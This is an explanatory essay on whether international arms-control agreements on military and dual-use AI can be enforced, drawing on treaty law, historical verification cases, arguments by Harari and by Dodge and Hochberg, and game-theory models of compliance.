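# Can international agreements on military and dual-use AI be enforced? The evidence from arms control

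## What enforcement between states means, and what AI rules would cover

Arms control means agreements by which states limit the weapons they develop, build, hold or use. In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, a study of historical cases for a Washington research institute, Scharre and Lamberth (2022) call arms control the exception, because states usually compete in military technology without any formal or informal restraint. There are now proposals to extend arms control to artificial intelligence (AI), including weapons that select their own targets and the powerful general-purpose models that companies build and armies use.

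Within a country, a court can rule against someone who breaks a contract, and police can enforce the ruling. Dunworth (2019), in *Compliance and Enforcement in WMD-Related Treaties*, a paper on weapons of mass destruction for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), notes that the international system has no supreme body with authority to punish a state that breaks an agreement. Instead, states make law for themselves by consent and can take measures against one another when one of them breaks it.

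### How a treaty comes to bind a state, and how it stops

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) sets out the rules for making and ending treaties. It largely records older custom, so lawyers apply its main rules even to the United States, which signed but never ratified it.

A treaty creates no duties for a state that has not consented to it. Usually a representative signs the text, and the state later ratifies it by formally telling the other members that it accepts the treaty as law. Some treaties bind on signature alone, if the negotiators agree to this. Between signing and ratifying, the state does not have to carry out the treaty, but it must not do anything that would defeat the treaty's purpose until it makes clear that it will not join. Once the treaty is in force, the state must carry it out in good faith and cannot use its domestic law as an excuse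 for failing to do so. A state may also attach a reservation, a statement that excludes or changes certain provisions for itself, unless the treaty forbids this or the reservation would contradict the treaty's purpose.

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Senate Consideration of Treaties* (2026), the US president submits a treaty to the Senate, where the Foreign Relations Committee can report it to the full Senate or take no action. A treaty left in committee stays pending indefinitely, even when a new Congress begins. If the committee reports it, the full Senate can vote on a "resolution of ratification", which needs two-thirds of the senators present and voting, so 34 can block it when all 100 vote. Attaching reservations takes only a simple majority. Arthur Rynearson explained in an interview on the Senate's website that the resolution's name is misleading, because the Senate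 only gives its consent and the president may then ratify the treaty. The high threshold has a precedent in the Continental Congress, when treaties took effect only after nine of the thirteen states had approved them, according to the U.S. Senate's *Advice and Consent*. A president's signature on an AI treaty therefore gives other governments little assurance that the United States will ratify it.

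Many arms treaties have a clause that lets a member lawfully withdraw after giving notice and waiting a fixed period. If a treaty has no such clause, the Vienna Convention permits withdrawal only if the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it, and the member must give twelve months' notice.

A "material" breach by another party can also release a state from its treaty duties. A breach is material if the violator repudiates the treaty or breaks a provision essential to its purpose. In a treaty between two states, the injured state may then suspend or end it. In a treaty with many members, the others can suspend or end it if they all agree, and a state that the breach specially affects can suspend it toward the violator. Any member can suspend its own duties if the breach "radically changes the position of every party". Disarmament is the obvious example, since one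 state that secretly rearms exposes all the rest, and a ceiling on AI development would presumably count as well. The suspending state must notify the others and wait three months, except in cases of special urgency.

These are default rules, and the drafters of an AI agreement could write their own. A long notice period would slow down a state that wants to break out and race ahead, but it would also restrict a state that has just discovered a rival cheating.

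Lamberth and Scharre (2023), in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, conclude that an agreement's legal form has had little effect on whether arms control succeeds. Armies used poison gas in the First World War despite a treaty, while the Missile Technology Control Regime, an informal arrangement on missile exports, has had some success. In their view, states comply mainly because they fear that others will respond to a violation in kind. That may well be right, but a binding agreement still establishes what counts as a breach and which responses are lawful, which a political declaration cannot do.

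### Compliance, verification and enforcement

Compliance means that a state's conduct matches what it agreed to, whatever the reason. Verification means gathering and judging evidence of whether it does. Enforcement is what other states do to penalize or stop a breach.

Verification worked tolerably well in Syria, but enforcement did not bring the government into compliance. *Compliance and Enforcement*, a course unit from the Peace Research Institute Frankfurt (Hoffberger-Pippan, Jakob and Klymova, 2025), recounts how Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, which required it to declare and destroy its whole arsenal. International inspectors supervised the destruction of everything it declared, but they also found gaps in the declarations, and investigators later traced several chemical attacks to the Syrian government. The other members responded by suspending some of Syria's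 membership rights and recommending limits on trade in certain chemicals with it. A new government announced that it would give up what remained of the arsenal, but only after the old one fell in December 2024.

Iklé (1960), in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, a RAND Corporation study, argued that the risk of detection deters a government only if it also expects the consequences to outweigh its gains. In an article the next year, he asked, "after detection—what?" Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, still considered this the fundamental question about compliance.

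### What other states can do about a breach

The possible answers run roughly from mild to severe, though nothing obliges a state to climb them in order.

1. Private complaint. Any member can raise its suspicion with the other government. Most treaties on weapons of mass destruction provide for consultation, and some lay down deadlines and a procedure for finding the facts.
2. Public accusation. Any government can make one, and so can the governing board of a treaty organisation. The board of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, has repeatedly censured Iran by majority vote.
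3. Matching the breach. Each state decides this for itself. It can suspend its own duties, leave the treaty, or take what lawyers call a countermeasure, an act against the violator in reply to the violation. Before they ratified the 1925 protocol against poison gas, Britain, France and the Soviet Union declared that it would no longer bind them if any one country broke it.
4. Trade penalties. A single state can impose them, or a group such as the European Union. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. No treaty was involved, but the same tool could serve to punish a breach of one.
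5. Security Council action. The Council, the United Nations body responsible for peace and security, can order sanctions that every member of the UN must apply, as it has against North Korea. After the 1991 Gulf War it ordered Iraq to give up its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons under international supervision.
6. Force. The Council can authorise it. Otherwise the UN Charter allows force only in self-defence, against an armed attack that has happened or is imminent, and a broken treaty is not in itself an armed attack. States have gone ahead regardless. When the United States and Britain invaded Iraq in 2003 over weapons that they alleged it still had, neither condition for self-defence was met, in the judgment of Hoffberger-Pippan and colleagues.

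Any of the Security Council's five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto a resolution. In 2017, Russia used its veto to end the mandate of the team that had been identifying those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. The United States and China, the two states whose conduct matters most for AI, can each block any Council order against them. The Council could act against a smaller country if none of the five vetoed the action.

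Courts add little to enforcement. The International Court of Justice, which hears disputes between states, has jurisdiction only where both sides have accepted it. Dunworth describes the cases the Marshall Islands brought against the nine nuclear-armed states for failing to negotiate disarmament. Of the nine, only the United Kingdom both belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted the Court's compulsory jurisdiction. In 2016 the Court dismissed that case too, because it found that the two countries had no dispute when the case was filed.

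Great powers can therefore use only those enforcement measures against each other that each can take on its own. Even then, UNIDIR's *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in Arms Control* (2019) finds that success in settling American and Russian disputes has often depended more on politics than on technique, and above all on whether both sides still wanted arms control for their own security.

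### Chips, data centres and training runs

Some of the proposed rules concern weapons, which need little explanation. Others concern the machinery that produces advanced AI, which does.

A modern AI model is a very large collection of numbers inside a computer program. A computation called a training run sets these numbers. The program guesses some piece of data, such as the next word in a text, and the computer measures how wrong the guess was and adjusts the numbers slightly to improve the next guess. It repeats this an enormous number of times. Later stages of the run reward the model for completing tasks.

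Ordinary processors are too slow for this. AI chips, many of them descended from graphics processors, do huge numbers of simple multiplications at once. Companies link thousands of them together in data centres, large buildings with heavy power and cooling equipment, and run them for weeks or longer. "Compute" can mean either the chips or the work they do. Lamberth and Scharre report that the compute used for the leading models grew ten billionfold between 2010 and 2022.

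Running a trained model takes far less computing per task than training it did. The trained model is also a file that can be copied and shared. Meta's language model LLaMA, for example, leaked onto an internet forum even though the company had tried to restrict access to it. A rule about compute is therefore most effective before and during training.

Treaty designers favor limits on compute because it is physical. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a University of Oxford report, that the other main ingredients, data and algorithms, are much harder to place under controls that another state can check. It also helps that a few countries control key steps in making chips. But compute is an imperfect measure of what a model can do. Between 2012 and 2021, the compute needed to reach a given score on one standard image-recognition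 test halved every nine months. If such progress continues, a fixed limit on compute will allow more capable models every year.

### Three things that a rule could cover

A treaty could hardly cover AI as a whole, which is more like electricity than like the submarine. Lamberth and Scharre compare a ban on all military AI to a nineteenth-century promise not to industrialise. A workable rule has to be limited to how armies use AI in war, which weapons they may build or hold, or who may have the inputs to advanced AI. Governments have spent years discussing the first two in the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons.

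Some rules on how states use military AI can be checked by observation. For example, states might agree that an armed ship without a crew must keep a set distance from other countries' vessels and give a recognised signal before it fires. An observer could tell whether a navy keeps this rule by watching the ship, without inspecting its software. Many other rules on use are harder to check. If governments promised that a human being would take every decision to launch a nuclear weapon, a rival could not observe whether they kept the promise, because those decisions are made inside a command post.

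For weapons, an example would be a ban on all small armed drones. An observer would need to see the drones and what they carry. The ban is deliberately wider than the fear behind it, which is of swarms that choose their own victims. A ban on only the autonomous ones would force inspectors to read the software, and the owner could install a different version after they left. Several Cold War treaties got around a similar difficulty by banning whole classes of missile, whether or not they carried nuclear warheads. The drawback is that armies also give up weapons that few people objected to, and with small drones that sacrifice looks very large.

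The third kind of rule concerns inputs. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes that any model whose training exceeds a set amount of compute should face outside audits, under a network of government AI safety institutes with the power to pause the work. An observer would have to know where the big clusters of chips are and what they are computing. Outsiders can learn something about the location because data centres give off heat and draw a great deal of power, two of the signs listed in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*. But even someone standing next to a machine can learn almost nothing about what it is computing without special tools, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Effective AI Governance Requires Verification* (2025). Harack and colleagues still expect that a few years of serious work could make rules on data centres checkable,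 but they have little hope for detailed rules on AI weapons.

Rules on inputs would have to reach companies, which train most of the leading models. Because treaties bind states, each government would have to bind its own companies through domestic law, much as members of the Chemical Weapons Convention must make chemical weapons a crime at home. Governments would also have to act quickly. Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026) warn in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* that the leading laboratories can alter global security faster than states can design regulations.

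What a rule covers also affects how other states may lawfully respond to a breach. If one state exceeds a limit on training, its rivals can resume training themselves, and the law of treaties would probably allow it. But the Vienna Convention does not let a state suspend a treaty's humanitarian provisions, such as rules that protect people in war, because an enemy has violated them. Dunworth thinks the same reasoning may rule out countermeasures where a treaty forbids the use of a weapon. Retaliating in kind, the easiest response for great powers, may therefore be unlawful for some AI rules, and for the others it would restart the race that the agreement was meant to prevent.

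## The case that patriots should accept shared rules on AI, and the case against

No outside power can make the United States or China obey a treaty on AI, so each government would have to want the treaty for its own nation's sake. The historian Yuval Noah Harari thinks a good nationalist should want one. Harari (2020), in *Read Yuval Harari's blistering warning to Davos in full*, made this case to the World Economic Forum in response to the view, which he attributed to the US president, that people must choose between nationalism and globalism.

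### Harari's argument

The argument has four steps.

1. Patriotism means caring about one's compatriots, and it does not require hating foreigners. In a 2022 interview in Air Mail, Harari gave the example of paying taxes so that a stranger at the other end of the country gets good healthcare.
2. Some dangers to those compatriots are beyond the power of any one nation to stop. Harari names nuclear war, ecological collapse and disruptive technology, above all AI and bioengineering.
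3. Rivals will hold back only in exchange for restraint by others. Almost every country says that it does not want killer robots, but that it cannot trust its rivals and so "must do it first".
4. A patriot therefore has reason to accept some shared rules, provided that they govern relations between nations and leave each nation's character alone.

The exchange of restraint for restraint is partly a reconstruction of Harari's argument. At Davos, he described the race and called for global rules but left the bargain implicit. His earlier essay *The age of disorder* (Harari, 2017) comes closer to stating it. In its hypothetical example, the United States bans the genetic engineering of human embryos. The ban does not stop scientists in North Korea, and if their work gave North Korea a military advantage, Washington would be tempted to drop its own ban. American restraint therefore protects Americans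 only if North Korea also holds back.

Harari asks less of patriots than he used to. In 2017 he thought that humankind would probably need "some kind of global identity and loyalty". By 2020 he wanted only a commitment to some global rules, which he said did not mean a world government, unlimited immigration or an end to national traditions. *Nexus* (2024) repeats the point, though it also asks nations to sometimes put the long-term interests of all people first. The argument is stronger when it asks only for shared rules, because caring about one's compatriots is reason enough to accept them.

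### The World Cup

Harari told the Davos audience that anyone who likes the football World Cup is already a globalist. Supporters are fiercely loyal to their national team, but France cannot play Croatia unless both accept the same rules. Neither side has to give up its flag or its wish to win. *Nexus* makes the same comparison with Brazil and Germany, and in Air Mail Harari called the tournament "a model for good nationalism", adding that people invented the offside rule.

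His comparison answers the claim that loyalty to a nation is incompatible with shared rules, but it is much less useful on the question of enforcement.

Football has a referee who can send players off for fouls committed in front of cameras, whereas an AI treaty would have no referee and a forbidden training run would be hidden inside a data centre. A football team that loses can also try again, as Croatia did when it lost the 2018 World Cup final to France and came third at the next tournament. A government that falls behind in AI may not expect another chance.

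Harari gives governments good grounds for that fear. In the same Davos speech, he recalled that a few countries such as Britain and Japan industrialised first and "went on to conquer and exploit most of the world", and warned that AI could repeat the pattern. *Nexus* describes how China was slow to adopt railways and steamships, suffered what the Chinese call the century of humiliations, and vowed never to fall behind again. In 2017 its government announced a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. For a country with this history, care for compatriots is also a reason to race to develop AI.

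Football's rules also define what winning is, an advantage that Harari does not mention. A striker who carries the ball into the net has not scored, so he gains nothing unless the referee misses it, but a state that secretly exceeds a limit on compute still has the model it trained. Teams also need agreed rules to have a match at all, whereas states can continue competing on AI without them. The game itself therefore gives teams a reason to accept the rules and keep most of them, and states would need to find a reason elsewhere.

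### Which dangers no nation can stop alone

Whether a patriot needs foreign cooperation depends on the danger, and Harari's list runs together several that behave differently.

Harari's argument is strongest for loss of control, in which AI systems act in ways that people can no longer correct. *Nexus* compares an out-of-control AI to a virus that endangers people in every country. No nation gains if power passes from humans to machines. A country's own caution does not protect it from another country's mistake, so each country has a reason to want rules that bind the others too. Each also has a reason to keep those rules, because cheating would put its own citizens at risk.

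All of this assumes that governments believe in the danger. In *AI and the Paradox of Trust*, a talk given in Beijing, Harari (2025) describes asking the people who lead AI development why they move so fast despite the risks. Almost all of them answer that they would prefer to be careful but cannot trust their competitors to slow down. When he then asks whether they could trust the superintelligent AI they are building, meaning AI far more capable than any person, the same people assure him that they could. This confidence undermines the case for a treaty, because a government that thinks its own engineers can keep control will see a race it might win rather than a shared danger.

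Rival states also mostly share an interest in preventing accidents. Harari warned in 2017 of calamitous consequences if AI took control of weapon systems and crucial decisions. A state can address part of this danger alone by testing its own weapons properly, but it cannot test its rival's, and two automated forces might misread each other and start a fight that neither government chose. Both sides would benefit from agreed rules on signals and safe distances, such as the one for uncrewed warships described earlier. They would also gain little from secretly ignoring such a rule, since a warning signal works only if the other side recognises it.

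The case for shared rules is weakest for military advantage, because the danger to one nation is what the other hopes to achieve. A nation can also do a good deal to protect itself alone, by building defences or staying ahead. According to Axios' *How AI, surveillance and biometrics could converge in a tech arms race* (2020), a report on Harari's Davos appearance, there is a consensus about the downsides of launching nuclear weapons, but countries and companies will believe that deploying AI first gives them an advantage.

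Rivals share an interest in a cheaper balance of power. In *Yuval Noah Harari on Donald Trump's Core Delusion* (Klein, 2026), a conversation with the journalist Ezra Klein, Harari points out that where only strength counts, every nation has to arm and none feels safer. He says that in the early twenty-first century governments spent on average 6 to 7 percent of their budgets on the military and about 10 percent on health, which he credits to a taboo on conquest. Lower military spending is a real benefit, but each side would still prefer to hold the advantage if it could.

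Countries other than the United States and China face a further difficulty. The title of The Week's *India can't afford to leave AI to Chinese or Americans* (2025) is a warning from Harari, and he may well be right. But an Indian patriot who accepts it has a reason to build advanced AI, and could easily see a treaty limiting it as a way to keep India behind.

### A reason to sign is not yet a reason to comply

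Suppose a government accepts Harari's argument and signs the treaty because its rival's restraint makes its own people safer. If it could then break the rules without anyone noticing, it would have both its rival's restraint and the forbidden capability. The care for compatriots that led it to sign would also give it a reason to cheat. Each government can suspect the other of making the same calculation, so the worry about untrustworthy rivals remains after they sign.

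Nothing in the four steps rules this out, because they cover only what protects a nation, not the value of keeping promises. A patriot has a reason to comply in two situations. In the first, the forbidden act is dangerous to the state that commits it, as with an AI that nobody can control. In the second, the other side would probably find out and respond, and the loss would outweigh the gain. The game theory in the next section starts from this second situation.

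Harari's own answer relies mainly on trust. In Beijing he urged people to build more trust in one another before they develop superintelligent AI. Axios reports that he credited the peaceful end of the Cold War to the United States persuading enough people around the world that it had everyone's interests at heart. This account seems too generous, since both sides also kept thousands of nuclear weapons ready. Harari's answer also offers little to a government that distrusts its rival for good reason.

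Harari was more persuasive in the conversation with Klein, where he said that a strong army together with a peace agreement is better than either alone. His evidence is that Israel's peace agreements with Egypt and Jordan held after Hamas attacked in October 2023. He concedes that fear of the Israeli army may be half the reason Egypt kept to its agreement. But Israel was also far stronger than Hamas, which had never signed a peace agreement with Israel and attacked anyway. Egypt and Hamas differ in many other ways, which limits what the comparison can show. Still, it suggests that a patriot could accept shared rules on AI while keeping the means to respond if others break them.

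### Kant, Appiah and Trump

Immanuel Kant faced the same problem in *Perpetual Peace* (1795). He proposed a federation of free states that would renounce war with each other and keep their independence. The federation would have no power to coerce them. Kant thought states would refuse to submit to a world republic, and he feared that a single power ruling them all would become despotic. He admitted that hostility could break out again at any time under his federation.

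Kant also required every state to be a republic, because citizens who have to pay for a war and fight in it will hesitate to start one. Harari sets no such condition. His rules would have to hold between governments of every kind, including China's, so they would cover the states that matter most for AI, but he could not rely on voters to restrain those states.

In his essay *Cosmopolitan Patriots* (1997), Kwame Anthony Appiah, a philosopher who grew up in Ghana, defends a patriotism in which people are attached to their own home and take pleasure in the fact that others have different ones. His father campaigned for Ghana's independence and also told his children to remember that they were citizens of the world, and Appiah sees no conflict between the two. His view supports Harari's promise to leave national character alone, but it asks patriots to value other people's ways of life, whereas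 Harari asks them only to notice that their own country's safety depends on what foreigners do.

Donald Trump took the opposite position at the United Nations in September 2018: "We reject the ideology of globalism, and we embrace the doctrine of patriotism." He said the United States would never surrender its sovereignty to an unelected global bureaucracy, and he denied that the International Criminal Court had any legitimate power over Americans. But he also said America would choose "independence and cooperation" over global governance. On AI, that position would seem to rule out an international agency with power over American companies but allow a deal between two governments that either could leave.

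Stephen Miller, Trump's deputy chief of staff for policy, has said that the real world is "governed by strength", by force and by power. When Klein played him a recording of the remark, Harari replied that if brute force were the only reality, people would still be living in tiny bands on the African savanna. That is a good answer to the claim that only force matters, but a weaker one to the fear that cooperation between great powers will not last, because large societies grew up with rulers and police to enforce their rules.

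### Dodge and Hochberg's case against AI arms control

*Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) makes the nationalist objection most directly. Michaela Dodge is a scholar at the National Institute for Public Policy, an American research institute, and Michael Hochberg is a physicist who has founded several semiconductor companies. They say the AI model Claude largely wrote the article's middle section, which surveys the state of AI. The argument they make in their own name does not depend on that section.

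They begin with politics, arguing that the United States and China want incompatible world orders and that AI is a means to the power to decide which one prevails. They draw on the strategist Colin Gray's idea that arms races are about politics. They quote the British disarmament campaigner Philip Noel-Baker's claim that science had joined all nations into one society with common interests, and call it "quite obviously nonsense". They are almost as critical of the Trump administration for claiming in its defence strategy that a decent peace acceptable to China is possible. In their view, that is for China to decide, and its conduct so far suggests otherwise.

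Some opponents of an AI arms control treaty argue that China wants one because it intends to cheat. In the United States and allied countries, domestic law generally backs a treaty, so Beijing can expect American companies to obey. In China, they say, the Communist Party would ensure that the rules had no effect, so the treaty would in practice bind only the side that respects law. They cite China's record of taking the benefits of trade agreements while avoiding the obligations, Germany's violations of the Versailles Treaty after the First World War, and the Soviet Union's poor compliance with nuclear agreements. They add that treaties limited what the United States could learn about the weapons they covered, while a country that cheated kept learning.

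Their other reason is that China is behind, particularly in the most advanced models and the hardware to run them, and would gain if everyone else slowed down while it tried to speed up. They want the United States to deny its adversaries the technology, help American and allied industry, and go "as quickly as possible".

Some of Dodge and Hochberg's precedents are weaker than others. Versailles is a poor guide to a bargain between equals, because the victors imposed it on Germany and did not accept the same limits themselves. It is more useful as a warning about political will. By their account, the other governments knew about the German violations and did nothing effective, so better inspection alone would not have saved the treaty.

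Their two reasons are also in tension. If a pause is so valuable to the country that is behind, that country has something to lose if it is caught cheating, because the leader would resume development. The Chinese government could still hope to cheat undetected and keep the benefits of the pause, but the more valuable the pause is to China, the more carefully it would have to weigh the risk.

### What reciprocal rules can answer

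The usual reply is that a sensible agreement would not rely on goodwill. Each side would restrain itself only while it had evidence that the other was doing the same, and it would keep the right and the ability to stop. Some draft agreements, examined in a later section, assume that the parties do not trust each other. Under such an agreement, the contrast between American courts and the Chinese Communist Party would matter less. An American company would still have to obey American law, but the government could lift the restriction once it had evidence of a Chinese breach.

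The right to respond to cheating answers the charge that arms control depends on naive trust, but that right is worth very little if one side can cheat unseen. Dodge and Hochberg assert in a single sentence that proprietary models make effective verification impossible. This is too hasty for rules on data centres, because Harack and colleagues think compliance with them could become checkable, but the objection stands for now for detailed rules on AI weapons.

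The lesson of Versailles also still applies. A government with proof of a breach may choose to ignore it because a response would be expensive or would wreck relations that it values for other reasons. If a treaty forbids research, the countries that comply still lose knowledge, and that loss grows with every month that cheating goes undetected.

Inspection cannot answer the objection that a pause helps whoever is behind. If a treaty capped training runs at the size of the largest American one, and the largest Chinese run were half as big, both countries could comply fully and China would still catch up while the United States stood still. If the treaty instead froze each country at its current level, the United States would keep its lead and China would have little reason to sign.

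How much this should trouble an American patriot depends on what the lead is for. Dodge and Hochberg expect governments to undermine any framework that really restricts them, insofar as AI helps them get what they want. An AI that escapes control advances no state's interests, so their prediction does not apply to the danger for which Harari's argument is strongest. It does apply to military AI that works as its owners intend. For rules on that kind of AI, a leading state would have to gain enough from its rival's restraint to make up for a shrinking lead.

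## Theories of why states keep or break arms agreements

A government that cares only about its own nation will still keep a treaty if cheating would harm the nation more than it would help. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can state this condition exactly, usually with the repeated prisoner's dilemma. According to *Information Systems in Treaty Regimes* (Dai, 2002), this simple model has largely shaped research on international institutions since the mid-1980s.

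### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

Suppose two states have agreed to limit a weapon. In each period, which might be a month or a year, each state either complies or secretly cheats. There are four possible payoffs in a period:

- T, for a state that cheats alone
- R, for each state when both comply
- P, for each state when both race
- S, for a state that complies while the other cheats

T is the largest, followed by R, P and S. If the states faced this choice only once, each would do better by cheating, whatever the other did. Both would therefore race, although both prefer R to P.

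When two states face the same choice repeatedly, one that cheats now can lose the other's cooperation later. How much that loss matters today depends on the discount factor d, a number between 0 and 1 that expresses how much the next period counts relative to the present one. If d is 0.9, a payoff one period away counts for 90 percent of the same payoff today, and a payoff two periods away counts for 81 percent.

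Now suppose that one state cheats, the other finds out after L periods, and both then race for ever. Complying would have given the cheater R in every period, which adds up to R/(1 − d). Cheating gives it T for L periods and P in every period after that, which adds up to:

T(1 − d^L)/(1 − d) + d^L × P/(1 − d)

The state does at least as well by complying if R/(1 − d) is no smaller than this sum. Multiplying both by (1 − d) and rearranging gives the condition for compliance:

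d^L ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

On the right, T − R is what the state gains in each period of undetected cheating, and T − P is how far its payoff falls when the race begins. The left side shrinks as L grows, so slow detection makes cheating more attractive. S does not appear because the condition describes only the cheater's choice, but it still matters to a government deciding whether to sign, which would receive S until it noticed the other side cheating.

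Suppose, as an invented example, that T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and d = 0.9. The right side is then 2/4, or 0.5. Since 0.9^6 is about 0.53 and 0.9^7 about 0.48, the state complies if its rival would find the cheating within six periods. Permanent compliance is worth 30 in total, compared with 28.7 for cheating found after six periods and 30.9 for cheating found after seven. If T rises to 20, the right side becomes 17/19, or about 0.895, and the state complies only if its rival would find the cheating within one period. Once T passes 21, the state cheats even if its rival would find the cheating after one period.

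Punishment can achieve no more than this in the model, because an endless arms race is the harshest response available. If the cheater expects its rival to forgive it after a while, the rival has less time to find the cheating.

### What a decisive lead in AI would change

If a breakthrough in AI could settle the competition between two states, T would be very high and the time available for detection would shrink towards zero. The race after discovery might also be a weaker punishment. In the example, the two states race as equals after the cheating is discovered, but a state that has secretly trained a superior model would start the race ahead. Suppose its head start gives it 2 in every later period instead of 1. With T back at 5, the right side rises to 2/3 and the time for detection falls from six periods to three. If the head start gives it 3 or more, the cheater does at least as well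 in the race as it did under the treaty, and discovery no longer deters it.

Much therefore depends on finding a forbidden training run before it ends. In *Proving the Negative*, an article on the lessons of arms control for designers of AI agreements, Daley (2026) argues that a regime provides information but no warning if it finds the run only after someone has trained and copied the model.

A government that expects the contest to end soon may also care less about later periods, which lowers d. With the original payoffs and d = 0.5, the rival has only one period to find the cheating.

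### False alarms, other countries and politics at home

In the model, a state that complies is never punished. In practice, an analyst may report a violation that did not happen, which would set off a permanent race. If the chance of this were 5 percent in each period, the value of compliance in the first example would fall from 30 to about 24. The states could agree on a milder response to limit the damage, but that would also make real cheating more attractive.

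The model also has only two players. When a treaty has many members, a return to racing hurts the countries that complied as well as the one that cheated, and each complying country may hope that another will punish the cheater.

A state also contains groups with different interests. In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) describe how political leaders negotiating trade agreements know that they will sometimes want to break the rules, when a struggling industry offers enough support in return for protection. They therefore set penalties high enough to stop constant cheating but low enough to allow occasional violations. Leaders who depend on a few large AI companies might well do the same.

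The assumption most favourable to arms control is that the rival always responds, which Iklé's 1961 question about what follows detection warned against taking for granted. The condition can take account of his point. If the rival responds with probability q, and the cheater otherwise carries on undisturbed, it becomes:

q × d^L ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

With the original numbers, if the chance of a response is 60 percent, the rival must detect cheating within one period, rather than six, to deter it. If the chance is 50 percent, cheating is worthwhile however quickly the rival detects it. L must include both the time the rival's inspectors need and the time the rival takes to conclude that cheating has occurred and respond.

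Some historical evidence supports Iklé's doubt. The historian Robert Kaufman, whom Downs and colleagues cite, found that the United States missed most of Japan's violations of the Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s, and that domestic politics discouraged officials from responding to those they knew about. For AI, Iklé's question implies that governments should decide how they will respond to a breach before they sign an agreement.

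### Why states do not simply let inspectors in

Rivals seldom open every site to each other, although doing so could save them the cost of an arms race if quick detection deters cheating. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, find this as puzzling as war. States spent $2.7 trillion on their armed forces in 2016, and they could in principle negotiate the same balance of power without that spending.

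Coe and Vaynman argue that inspectors learn more than whether a state is complying. Someone who checks a military base for forbidden weapons also learns how to attack the base. They call this the transparency-security trade-off. A deal has to reveal enough to assure one side that the other is complying, but not so much that the side doing the checking would rather use what it has learned in a war or an arms race.

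In their model, one state might arm in secret and the other watches it. The watching state can offer better terms on whatever the two are disputing, as a reward for not arming, and can withdraw them if it detects cheating. If it relies only on its own intelligence, a deal is possible when:

d × [p + m(1 − p)] × V ≥ d × p × G − k

Here p is the chance that one period of secret arming succeeds, and m is the chance that the watching state detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. V is the value the deal creates by sparing both sides the costs of arming and conflict. G is how much better off the cheater would be with the new weapon than if it were caught and punished, and k is the cost of the attempt. The left side is the largest reward the cheater could lose, multiplied by the chance of losing it. The right side is the cheater's expected gain. Inspection raises m, which makes the condition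 easier to meet, but it may also give the watching state an advantage in a conflict. In an appendix, Coe and Vaynman obtain similar results when both states can arm and watch each other.

They conclude that if inspection revealed only whether a state was complying, rivals could always reach a deal, however great the temptation to cheat. With perfect monitoring, a state would learn at once if its rival armed, and would respond just as effectively as it would have without a treaty. The treaty would leave it no weaker, and both sides would save money until one of them armed.

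This sounds more hopeful than the prisoner's dilemma, in which a large enough T defeats any agreement that leaves even one period for cheating. But the reward still has to be worth at least as much to the arming state as the weapons would be. A country that expects AI to give it lasting dominance would want an enormous reward for holding back, and its rival might not be able to provide it. Daley similarly concludes that the leader in such a race would have no incentive to take part in monitoring. The model also leaves out false alarms, although Coe and Vaynman note that a high rate of them would make a deal harder to sustain.

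### The evidence from Iraq, the 1930s and the Cold War

Coe and Vaynman test their explanation on arms races that account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries.

The United States wanted proof that Saddam Hussein had given up Iraq's weapons programmes while it was also trying to overthrow him. The CIA had penetrated inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. The office that had concealed the weapons programmes also ran Saddam's personal security, and his palaces were large enough to hide weapons work. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, almost always at sites connected with Saddam's security, and American officials took this as a sign of hidden weapons. Iraq also planned to restart the programmes once sanctions ended, so fear for Saddam's safety may not have been its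 only motive for obstructing them, but the choice of sites is strong evidence that this fear was an important one.

Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which spies could see under construction. They failed to limit armies and air forces, because verifying those limits would have required inspectors. Britain opposed inspection partly because its own stocks of war material had run dangerously low. If inspections had revealed the shortage, France would have had reason to doubt Britain's promise to defend it.

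The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated twice over intermediate-range missiles, which were mobile and therefore hard to count by satellite. In the first round, from 1980 to 1983, the Americans proposed inspections anywhere at any time, but later decided they could not accept such inspections themselves. In the second round, they proposed permanent access to one production plant and designed a sensor that would show whether a missile leaving it was a banned type, without revealing technical details of other missiles. The two sides signed a treaty in 1987.

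The missile talks fit the theory well, but much of the evidence comes from what officials said about the danger of spying, and officials who dislike a treaty have a reason to exaggerate that danger. The Soviet leadership eventually decided that its own generals had been doing so, mainly to hide waste and incompetence. The trade-off may therefore always have been milder than it looked in the first round.

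The trade-off implies that governments can agree on AI limits that outsiders can check from a distance, or on limits that need inspectors but expose few secrets. A ceiling on training runs would probably need a device like the missile sensor that could confirm what a cluster of chips is doing while revealing almost nothing else. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) outlines several such devices, but engineers have yet to build or stress-test many of them. Better instruments may not be enough, because technology that improves monitoring can also improve espionage, according to *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021).

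### Missiles, germ weapons and AI

The trade-off is worse for some technologies than for others. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) explains the difference with two variables. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell a technology's military use from its civilian use. It depends on what the technology looks like, how a country develops it, where the country puts it, and how fast the civilian version can become a weapon. Integration is how widely armies and the civilian economy use the technology. It tends to be high when the technology is cheap and has many uses. High integration makes inspection riskier because inspectors could see many other secrets.

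| Technology | Distinguishability | Integration | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-range missiles, since 1970 | High | Low | Treaties with various kinds of checking |
| Nuclear technology | Low | Low | Treaty with intrusive inspection |
| Warships | High | High | Treaties that states check through their own intelligence |
| Germ weapons, since 1953 | Low | Low in armies, high in the economy | Ban without agreed checks |
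| AI | Low, probably | High, increasingly | Vaynman and Volpe expect failure |

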